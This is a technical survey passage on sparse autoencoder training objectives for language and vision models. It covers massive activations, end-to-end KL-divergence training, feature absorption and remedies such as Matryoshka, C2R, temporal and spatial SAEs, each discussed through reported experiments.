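In the middle layers of many language models, one direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that its share ranged from 70 to 99.9% across ten models. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that receive attention largely regardless of the input.

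Explained variance is not very informative in such a model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance in all the other directions, which together held only about 0.11% of the total.

Massive activations also distort which latents look important. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs from different random starting points on the same activations, and ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's loss. In five models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents, on average, had no close match in another run. Among 50 latents picked at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

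This happens because TopK limits the number of active latents but not their magnitudes. Suppose an activation is (30, 0), where the first axis is the massive direction. One latent with direction (1, 0) and value 30 reconstructs it perfectly. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and a value of 25 each, because their second components cancel. Many other combinations work equally well, and each training run ends up with a different one. If a researcher then deletes the first of the two latents, the reconstruction becomes (15, −20), and the −20 is a new error in a direction that may affect the model's outputs. In the four models where Delisle and Tan checked, removing only this off-axis part of a top latent did 88 to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole latent.

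An L1 penalty discourages these combinations because it penalizes one latent with an activation of 30 less than two with activations of 25. Newer SAEs omit this penalty because it causes shrinkage. When Delisle and Tan added it to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Most of the top 50 still pointed partly along the massive direction, so they were more reproducible but not necessarily more informative.

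Their main fix is to remove the massive direction from the activation before encoding and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 then recurred, and the reconstructions damaged the models' predictions up to 44% less at the same sparsity. The two Gemma 2 models, whose variance was the least concentrated, didn't have the problem.

### Reconstructions and random points

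Another way to judge a reconstruction is to compare its effect on the model with that of other points equally far from the true activation. This requires a measure of how much the model's predictions have changed. If p is the original probability distribution over the next token and q is the new one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when q gives a low probability to tokens that were likely under p. Unlike the prediction loss, it covers the whole distribution. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the modified model gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the first token comes next, the loss hasn't changed, but the KL divergence is 0.64.

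In 2024, Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions and compared the results with those from random points at the same distance from the true activations. Over 2 million tokens, the KL divergence from the model's original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions, depending on the layer, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. Shrinkage didn't cause the difference, because rescaling the true activation to the length of the reconstruction barely changed the predictions. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

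Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* but attributed much of the gap to the choice of random points. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a vector drawn uniformly from all directions lies mostly along those where activations vary little, and the model may be insensitive to changes there. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the activation along the difference between the vectors in each pair. These perturbations generally changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

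So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful. But if a dictionary had captured what the model uses, its errors should do *less* harm than ordinary variation of the same size, and at layer 6 they did about as much.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions affect the model much as real activations do. As the experimenters moved an activation step by step towards a target activation, the model's output changed fastest around step 41 when the target was a real activation or its reconstruction, and around step 52 when it was random.

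In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of an SAE's error vector, and that large SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as small ones. These patterns suggest that a different training objective might remove some of the error.

### The end-to-end objective

By mid-2024, researchers routinely measured how much a reconstruction damages the model's predictions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, used this as its primary measure of fidelity. Scores on such a measure depend heavily on the baseline. An older scale set zero at the result of replacing the whole activation with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that the GPT-4 dictionary from Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on this scale, despite the large loss it caused.

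Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, turned the damage to the predictions into the training objective. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its next-token probabilities.
2. Encode and decode the activation at one layer, and put the reconstruction in its place.
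3. Run the remaining layers on the reconstruction to get new probabilities.
4. Compute the loss, which is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities plus an L1 penalty on the code.
5. Pass the gradient back through the remaining layers and adjust the SAE, leaving the model's own weights fixed.

This loss doesn't compare the reconstruction with the activation at all. An SAE trained this way can be called output-only. Braun and colleagues worried that its reconstructions might lead to the right prediction through a different computation, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. They therefore trained a layer-matching version as well, which adds the squared error at the later layers:

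loss = KL + φ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) + β × (mean of ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖² over later layers k)

Here xₖ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂ₖ is the activation there after the replacement. The loss still has no error term for the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can leave out directions that later layers don't use.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before layer 6. Each started with 46,080 latents, and all three worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts.

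| SAE | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Layer-matching | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents as either alternative, and the same was true at layers 2 and 10. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra compute doesn't seem to explain the gain, because neither a wider dictionary nor twice as much data noticeably improved the standard SAE. With 7 bits per value and an index that covers only live latents, the upper bound on description length is about 1,500 bits per token for the standard SAE and about 770 for the layer-matching one.

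Some of the saving came from ignoring the massive direction at tokens where it has little effect on the model's outputs. Before layer 10, the direction of greatest variance was almost exactly that of the massive activations at the first token. At all other tokens, replacing the value along this direction with one from another text produced a KL divergence of only 0.01, the lowest of the 30 leading directions. The standard SAE reproduced the direction accurately at every token, and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it. The layer-matching SAE had only two such latents. It reproduced the direction almost perfectly at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262).

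### Labels for end-to-end latents

To check whether the latents were interpretable, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a label for each of about 200 latents per SAE. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the label to predict the latent's values on other text. At a similar L0, the layer-matching and standard SAEs had indistinguishable scores. Among SAEs that worsened the original model's predictions by a similar amount, the layer-matching latents scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10.

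The advantage therefore seems to come from needing fewer active latents for the same performance, not from having clearer latents at a given sparsity. The test also used only passages on which a latent activated strongly, so it provides little evidence of whether the labels fit weak activations.

End-to-end training appeared to reduce feature splitting. The standard dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the corresponding layer-matching latents fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. The directions learned end to end were also less tightly clustered. The objective plausibly explains this, because distinguishing "led by" from "posted by" may help to rebuild an activation but have little effect on the next prediction. The dictionary may therefore also omit a distinction that the model represents but seldom uses.

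### A short finetune

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step requires running the original model, running the modified one and passing gradients back. Researchers also can't stop the model at the SAE's layer, shuffle activations from different texts, or reuse stored activations for several SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimated that for six SAEs at a middle layer, end-to-end training could multiply the compute needed to collect activations by as much as 48.

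Karvonen instead trains on squared error as usual and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The two terms differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so the method rescales the KL term at every batch to equal the squared error. This short finetune reduced the increase in prediction loss by 20 to 50%.

On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen compared the finetune with SAEs trained on both terms throughout, using 500 million tokens for each. The finetune matched or beat full training at k = 40, 80 and 160, and took about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and hadn't finished converging. The time saved could exceed 90% for larger models or when several SAEs share stored activations.

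A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, a very small adjustment, achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the damage must have a simple cause. That cause may be related to the linearly predictable part of the error that Engels, Smith and Tegmark found.

The benefits for interpretation are less clear. Karvonen used SAEBench, a suite of tests whose reliability is disputed, and the results depended on the architecture. Finetuning made ReLU SAEs better at predicting concepts from single latents and at changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent, with better results on removing spurious correlations and worse results on separating attributes. SAEs trained on both terms throughout scored notably lower on several tests than SAEs trained on squared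 error, despite similar prediction losses.

Training can also use information about outputs without minimizing the KL divergence. Olmo and colleagues kept the squared error but changed TopK to favor latents whose removal would change the prediction loss most, as estimated from its gradient. On GPT-2 Small, the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly less than those from ordinary TopK. Pushing activations along a latent's direction also raised the probability of its associated tokens, on average, over five times as much as with ordinary TopK latents.

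Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, calculated how strongly small changes in each direction affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They then trained SAEs on only the 1,536 most influential of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. These SAEs did slightly better than the same design trained on full activations in classification tests that allowed very few latents, but no better when the tests allowed more. The benefit may be limited partly because a direction with little average influence can still matter in particular contexts.

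### Preserving linear readouts

Researchers often want to know what information an activation contains as well as what the model will output. They test for this information with a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates fitted to predict some property, such as whether a review is positive. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) introduced DPSAE, an SAE trained to preserve these readouts.

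Let the rows of X be n activations and the rows of X̂ their reconstructions. For a list y of target values, one per activation, the best readout under ridge regression, which penalises large weights, makes the predictions K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. DPSAE draws random targets, compares the predictions from X with those from X̂, and adds the relative difference, called decoder distortion, to the squared error. No labelled concepts are necessary.

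The new term reduces the dominance of high-variance directions. In a simplified case where the reconstruction can only keep or drop whole directions, dropping one whose squared values sum to s increases the loss by s under squared error and by (s/(s + nλ))² under the new term. With nλ = 1, the increases for s = 100 and s = 1 are 100 and 1 under squared error, but 0.98 and 0.25 under the new term. Dropping the larger direction still increases the loss more, but by a factor of about 4 instead of 100.

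The squared error is still necessary because rotating all the activations would preserve every refitted readout but give the model's later layers inputs they can't use.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with one SAE in each pair using the new term (DPSAE) and the other not. On held-out activations, DPSAE had 10.6 to 11.4% less decoder distortion and marginally better reconstruction. Its reconstructions also preserved the model's outputs better on ordinary text, with a KL divergence 1 to 2.6% lower than the paired SAE's. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on prompts where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to, so an average over ordinary text can hide damage to a specific ability.

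Concepts also didn't become easier to find in individual latents. Deshpande tested one matched pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M by training classifiers that could use only five latents each. Across 60 families of concepts, DPSAE's average AUROC was about 0.004 lower than the other SAE's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single pair can't show that DPSAE is generally worse, but the result doesn't support the hope that preserving readouts also produces cleaner latents. A concept may be present in the whole reconstruction but spread over many latents, in which case labelling them one by one won't reveal it.

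### The same outputs by another route

The main objection to end-to-end training is that a dictionary can preserve the model's outputs without representing what the model uses to produce them. Matching the outputs does not rule this out, whereas a perfect reconstruction of the activations would, because identical activations lead to identical computations in every later layer.

The output-only SAEs confirm this concern. The model predicted about as well with them as with the standard SAE, but its activations differed much more from the original ones at every later layer. At layer 6, the output-only SAEs' reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the true activations (excluding the first token), compared with 92% for the standard SAE. The model can still work with such short reconstructions because its layers normalise activations before using them. Runs with different random seeds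 also produced quite different latents, so many dictionaries can apparently give similar outputs.

Lee and Heimersheim tested the latents more directly by pushing activations along their directions and measuring the KL divergence. At similar values of L0, output-only latents had the least effect of the three kinds. Layer-matching latents had less effect than standard ones for small pushes, but the gap narrowed as the pushes grew. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that output-only directions are spread more evenly across activation space, including parts that have little effect on the model. Because the test used latents that were inactive in the text, it measures how well they can steer the model rather than what they do when they fire naturally.

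Matching later layers answers much of the objection. The layer-matching SAE's errors in late layers were very similar to the standard SAE's, and its latents were similar across seeds. These results make a wholly different computation unlikely, but the individual latents could still divide up the activation differently from how the model does.

Karvonen keeps the squared error at the SAE's own layer in the finetuning loss, alongside the KL divergence. Finetuning on the KL divergence alone gave virtually the same validation loss as using both terms, but much worse squared error. Including the squared error therefore has almost no effect on output quality, so there is little reason to train on outputs alone.

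Braun and colleagues also argue that explanations which account for more of a model's performance are better, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. This is a good reason to reject a dictionary that damages the model's outputs, but it doesn't show that a dictionary is correct if it preserves them. Karvonen raises the possibility that end-to-end SAEs score low on benchmarks because they are *more* faithful to representations that are inherently tangled. Testing this would require interventions on single latents, because neither the benchmarks nor the output loss can settle it.

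## Training objectives that control when latents fire

Squared error, description length and KL divergence each measure a whole reconstruction or a whole code, not directly whether a particular latent fires every time its feature is present. A dictionary can therefore do well on all three even if its latents sometimes fail to fire in ways nobody would guess from their labels. Researchers have proposed many extra loss terms that directly shape when latents fire, usually to fix one defect.

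### Absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and "snake" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. The activation for "sun" is then s, and the activation for "snake" is s + t, because "snake" also starts with S. The natural dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "snake". Another dictionary keeps s for the "starts with S" latent but gives the snake latent the direction (s + t)/√2. On "snake", the snake latent can then reconstruct the activation perfectly with a value of √2, while the "starts with S" latent does not fire. The encoder can produce this pattern by giving the "starts with S" latent the weights s − t, which make its raw value 1 on "sun" and 0 on "snake".

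Both dictionaries have zero error, but on "snake" the second lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. In a TopK SAE, it also frees a slot for another feature. Every standard sparsity constraint therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the snake latent has absorbed part of the general latent's function. The general latent now fires on tokens that start with S, except "snake", and a researcher who finds it inactive on a token may wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the first letter there.

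*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption with a SAEBench test of how often the general latents for a first letter fail to fire when a latent for the specific word does. For BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the rate averaged 0.19 over five runs. It was 0.15 on Llama 3 8B and below 0.01 on Qwen3-8B.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, make this kind of silence costly. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. If the first m latents give the reconstruction

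x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

then the loss is the sum of ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖² over several values of m, the largest of which covers the whole dictionary. Jin and colleagues used five, at 1/32, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the 65,536 latents.

A short prefix has to reconstruct every activation with few latents, so it tends to contain common, general features. Suppose a prefix contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "snake". If the general latent fires on "snake", the prefix reconstructs s and misses t, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the prefix reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every prefix that contains the general latent without the specific one. Absorption still saves a slot in the full dictionary, so the incentive remains, but the added loss works against it. Absorption doesn't add this loss when both latents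 fall between the same two prefix boundaries.

In the five-run comparison, Matryoshka SAEs cut the absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.04. They also did best on two intervention tests. A single run scored 0.117 at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, compared with 0.035 for BatchTopK, and 0.037 at changing a classifier's predictions for one class without affecting the others, compared with 0.005 for BatchTopK.

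One drawback of Matryoshka training is worse reconstruction, since a latent that has to serve several prefixes can't specialise fully for the complete dictionary. Jin and colleagues report the KL divergence caused by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, as a percentage of the KL divergence caused by zeroing the activation. The figure was 3.79% for BatchTopK and 4.03% for Matryoshka, so Matryoshka did about 6% more damage to the model's predictions. The difference is small, and at layer 20 of the same model Matryoshka did slightly better than BatchTopK.

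The other drawback is hedging. When a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated features a latent each, a latent that mixes them has lower squared error. Suppose that, in a dataset with many snakes, one S-word in five is "snake", and a prefix has room for only one latent. The direction that minimises the error is 0.97s + 0.23t rather than s, because a slight tilt towards "snake" reduces the error on a fifth of the words by more than it adds on the rest. A researcher who steered the model with this "starts with S" latent would also push it slightly towards snakes. The loss on the full dictionary counteracts the tilt, because a tilted latent cannot reconstruct "sun" exactly on its own. Short prefixes are still narrow dictionaries, however, so a Matryoshka SAE has less absorption but more hedging.

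### One dictionary for many sparsity budgets

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, nest reconstructions in a different way. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the latents afresh for each activation by how strongly they fire. If x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j strongest, the loss is

(‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²) / K

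A TopK SAE works well only near the k it was trained with. A researcher who wants a shorter explanation of an activation can't just keep the strongest 32 of 128 active latents, because the SAE has learned to rely on all 128 together. Many latents that fire among the top 128 almost never reach the top 32, so keeping only 32 nearly removes them from the dictionary.

At every budget up to 128, one HierarchicalTopK SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B with K = 128 matched or beat the explained variance of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. Above 128, BatchTopK extrapolated better. The extra loss terms need almost no extra compute, because a running sum over the ranked latents gives all the reconstructions in one pass. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, against 9.92 for a TopK SAE with equally optimised code. Computing only every eighth term worked just as well.

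At 128 active latents, the HierarchicalTopK SAE had almost the same interpretability score as at 32, whereas ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower as they became less sparse. This helps a reader who wants to start with a short explanation and lengthen it as needed. But the method probably makes absorption worse. In the snake example, at j = 1, the absorbed latent reconstructs the whole activation, while the natural dictionary leaves an error of 1. The first term of the loss therefore adds to the incentive for absorption that the Matryoshka loss counteracts. Balagansky and colleagues didn't report absorption.

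### Consistency across a batch

Jin and colleagues trace absorption to the fact that ordinary penalties treat each activation separately. Their remedy, C2R (cross-sample consistency regularization), penalises pairs of latents according to how they fire over a whole batch. Let Zᵢ be the list of latent i's values over the batch, and let j be the latent whose dictionary direction is closest to that of i. With ρ for the cosine of the angle between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative, the added term is the average over all latents of

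ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

The length ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so a few more firings add little to the length of a latent that already fires often. In a batch with 96 ordinary S-words and four snakes, the natural dictionary's general latent fires 100 times at a value of 1 and its snake latent fires four times at 1. The lengths are 10 and 2, for a total of 12. With absorption, the general latent fires 96 times at 1 and the snake latent four times at √2, and the total rises to 9.80 + 2.83 = 12.63. The L1 penalty is instead lower for the absorbed dictionary, at 101.66 compared with 104 for the natural one.

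The factor ρ² restricts the penalty to latents that look redundant. It is zero for the perpendicular directions s and t, and 0.5 for s and (s + t)/√2. When Jin and colleagues removed this factor, the penalty merged unrelated latents and the damage to the model's predictions more than quadrupled.

They also prove a limited guarantee. Let α be the share of the general feature that has moved into the specific latent. The sum of the two lengths increases with α only above the threshold

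1 / (1 + √(A/B))

where A is the total squared value of the general feature on tokens without the specific one, and B is the total squared value of the specific feature's own component. Among 4,555 pairs from trained SAEs, 88.1% were above their threshold. The median ratio A/B was about 82, which puts the threshold near 0.10. Below it, the sum of lengths slightly favours *more* absorption, so only the factor ρ², which shrinks as the directions separate, can push α all the way to zero.

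C2R reduced absorption from 0.19 to 0.07 over five runs, and its reconstructions damaged predictions about 2% less than those of plain BatchTopK. C2R is therefore the better choice where fidelity matters most. Matryoshka SAEs had lower absorption in every setting except Qwen3-8B, where the rate was already tiny.

### Ties between neighbouring tokens

Ordinary SAE latents often respond to details of single tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, and seldom to what a passage is about. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training that treats tokens as unrelated. A passage about photosynthesis stays on the topic of plant biology from one word to the next, even as the grammar changes. They reserve the first 20% of the latents for high-level features, apply a two-level Matryoshka loss, and add a term that encourages the high-level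 latents to activate similarly on adjacent tokens.

For a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens, let uᵢ be the high-level code of the later token in pair i and vᵢ that of the earlier one. With s for cosine similarity, the term is the average over i of

−log [ exp s(uᵢ, vᵢ) / (exp s(uᵢ, v₁) + … + exp s(uᵢ, v_N)) ]

plus the same expression with the roles of u and v exchanged. It is small when each token's code resembles that of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. The comparison with other texts is essential. If a loss rewarded only similarity between neighbours, the SAE could satisfy it with the same high-level code for every token in the dataset. Here, identical codes would give log N in each half of the term, which is no better than guessing the pairs at random.

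On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level latents changed more smoothly between neighbouring tokens than the corresponding latents of a Matryoshka SAE. A latent's largest jump, relative to the change in the activation, averaged 0.10 rather than 0.15. The low-level latents were less smooth than the Matryoshka SAE's, at 0.15 against 0.12. The high-level result isn't strong evidence by itself, since the loss directly rewards smoothness. Using simple classifiers to read properties of the text from the latents was a more informative test. The classifiers identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better than with the other SAEs, and did about as well on parts of speech. The SAE was trained without labels for any of these properties.

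Bhalla and colleagues also tested variants of the design on Pythia-160M. Replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on subject and 10 on context. Pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy on context by 11 points but lowered it on parts of speech by 10. The choice of which tokens to pair therefore partly determines which concepts the dictionary contains.

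They then applied the SAE to a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Latents for violence and crime were more active in the rejected replies, as expected, but so were latents for formal language and quotations. When they inspected the pairs, they found that raters had often chosen a useless reply, usually a short one, over a harmful one. A model trained on these choices might learn to avoid long, formal answers. The corresponding list of latents from a Matryoshka SAE included ones for bicycle parts and data management, which didn't help explain the choices.

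### Predictable context and new information

The assumption that tokens are unrelated follows from the form of the loss. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows this by interpreting the loss in Bayesian terms, where minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable codes under some prior. Because the penalty is a sum of one term per token, the prior is that codes are independent across tokens and equally sparse throughout a text. Real activations fit neither assumption. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance, and activations occupied steadily more dimensions as a text went on.

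Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each code into a predictable part p and a novel part n, and minimises

‖x − D(p + n)‖² + λR(n)

where R is a sparsity penalty. An attention layer computes p from the codes of earlier tokens, with the current token determining only how much weight each of them gets. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes n from whatever p leaves unexplained. Only n has to be sparse, and only n is assumed to be independent between tokens, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may also be wrong.

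On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73 to 79% of the variance in three kinds of text, about the same as BatchTopK. The predictable codes were more similar to the slowly changing part of the activations (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the fast part (0.18), while the novel codes were more similar to the fast part (0.75) than to the slow part (0.19). Ordinary SAE codes were in between but closer to the fast part (about 0.54, versus 0.35 for the slow part). In stories, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is unexpectedly the verb, the predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, whereas ordinary SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one.

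However, the result is harder to use than an SAE's code as an explanation of a single activation. The predictable part makes up about three quarters of the length of the reconstruction, and nothing keeps it sparse, so researchers can't read it as a short list of labelled latents, though they can see its structure by comparing tokens. Only the novel part suits the usual labelling procedure. The method better captures how a text unfolds, but it loses the brevity that made SAEs attractive.

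### Fragmented objects in images

Vision models have the same problem in two dimensions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling an image's patches, along with their codes, doesn't change an ordinary SAE's loss. The loss therefore doesn't favor one latent that covers a whole staircase over several that each cover scattered pieces of it. In practice, the map of where a latent fires often has holes inside the object.

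Their Spatial-SAE also splits each code in two. It estimates a smooth part s for each patch from the neighbouring patches alone, and a local part r from the remainder. Besides the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, the loss contains

(μ/2) [ Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ]

where the sums with wᵢⱼ run over pairs of neighbouring patches. It penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbours and rewards differences between their local codes. The middle term stops the local codes from growing without limit.

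On synthetic images with known concepts, Mencattini and colleagues compared the method with ordinary SAEs in 300 matched settings for each of four types of encoder. The method recovered the true directions better in every comparison with TopK and BatchTopK and in about 86% of those with ReLU, but its reconstructions were always worse. With JumpReLU, it did better on both measures in nearly every comparison. Adding the spatial penalty to the two-part encoder improved detection of when concepts were present by up to 6.9 percentage points. The synthetic images were built to contain smooth regions and small local details, but were not sampled from the exact model behind the loss.

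On DINOv2, a vision model whose true features are unknown, the best latent for each labelled object class reached 65.4% of the accuracy of a supervised classifier, up from 57.5% for an ordinary TopK SAE. A language model also rated the latents as more consistent, without knowing their origin. The loss in explained variance ranged from 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image to 0.37 for those that change fastest. Mencattini and colleagues measured only reconstruction at these fine scales, so the vision model may still use the missing detail. They argue that concepts don't occur at such scales, which may be true for staircases and ceilings.

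### Rare features and reweighted errors

A latent for a rare feature seldom has a chance to enter the top k, so it can die before it learns a useful direction. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) directly control how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias during training, so that it fires sparsely but does not die. They prove that their algorithm finds every true feature when the activations follow their statistical model, in which each activation is a sum of a few feature directions with nonnegative weights. In their example, an activation combines "muddy footprint" and "broken window" just before the language model predicts "burglary".

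This is a stronger kind of result than a high recovery rate in one simulation, because it covers all data of the assumed form. It doesn't cover activations that depart from that form, for example when a feature is a curved surface. A practical variant, Group Bias Adaptation, reached the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found more consistent latents across repeated runs than TopK. SAEs with an L1 penalty were also consistent but reconstructed less well at the same sparsity.

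C2R may also work less well on rare features, since its penalty grows with how often a latent fires. Jin and colleagues found no sign that absorption was worse for the rarer letters of the alphabet, and Q, J and X all had absorption rates below 0.1. But they describe the dictionary they tested only as a BatchTopK SAE, so this result may not show how well the penalty works on rare features.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about recovery in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In their theory, an SAE trained on reconstruction alone is guaranteed to recover all the true features only if they are so sparse that hardly any two are ever active together. Suppose one feature has its own axis and two others point in opposite directions along a second axis. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the opposite pair mostly cancels.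 The SAE then assigns the features values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

To reduce the problem, they multiply each coordinate of the reconstruction error by the coordinate's variance raised to a power α, then square the result. They do this on the theory that coordinates with high variance mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M with α = 1, the interpretability score rose at all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points and by 3.8 on average.

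Reweighting can't recover the cancelled features in the example, since the activation (0.5, 0.2) no longer contains the information. The choice of weights also fits poorly with the evidence on massive activations. Delisle and Tan obtained more reproducible latents by removing the direction with the most variance before encoding, whereas these weights make the SAE reconstruct high-variance coordinates even more accurately. Therefore, better scores might come from latents that describe the dominant coordinates well, whether or not the model relies on them.

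### Separating directions and sharpening selection

Latents that take over from a general latent lie close to it, so another remedy for absorption is to push all dictionary directions apart. OrtSAE does this by penalising the cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B from 0.19 to 0.08, but 4.6% of its latents were dead in one run, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

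In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) penalise the squared inner products between all pairs of directions. To save compute, they use a random sample of 1,024 directions at each step. In 2,304 dimensions, 65,536 directions can't all be exactly perpendicular, but the typical cosine can in principle fall to about 0.02. They wanted to let researchers change one concept without disturbing others. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with a latent for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the right answer, 624.

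The penalty didn't reduce accuracy on school mathematics problems, and interpretability scores stayed similar. However, Miller and colleagues also finetuned the language model with the SAE in place, so their dictionary describes a model that has adapted to the SAE rather than the original model. If a model stores two related features at an acute angle, any penalty on closeness, including C2R's, will also distort them.

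TopK has a different problem, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) addresses for vision models. A latent that narrowly misses the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss doesn't constrain its value, and it may stay just below the cut-off on many unrelated images. The paper adds an L1 penalty on these unselected values. The penalty doesn't apply to selected values, so it doesn't shrink them. It also skips any latent that wasn't selected for any image in the batch, because nothing would stop the penalty from making that latent permanently inactive.

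The interpretability score measures how similar the images that strongly activate a latent are to one another. With k = 32 on one image classifier, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.47 with no change in reconstruction quality. On CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. An alternative penalty, the sum of a code's values divided by the code's length, concentrates each code in fewer latents. It improved interpretability less, but it made reconstructions better and less sensitive to changing k after training, the problem HierarchicalTopK addresses.

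### Why the interpretability score barely moves

The language-model studies that report a score from labels and a judge show small changes, with one exception.

| Change in training | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK to Matryoshka (Jin and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| BatchTopK to OrtSAE (Jin and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| BatchTopK to C2R (Jin and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.931 | 0.931 |
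| BatchTopK to Temporal SAE (Bhalla and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK to Temporal SAE (Bhalla and colleagues) | Pythia-160M | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Uniform to reweighted error (Cui and colleagues) | Pythia-160M | 0.761 | 0.798 |

The studies used different judges and test passages, so scores can be compared only within a row. Matryoshka training removed four fifths of the measured absorption without changing the score.

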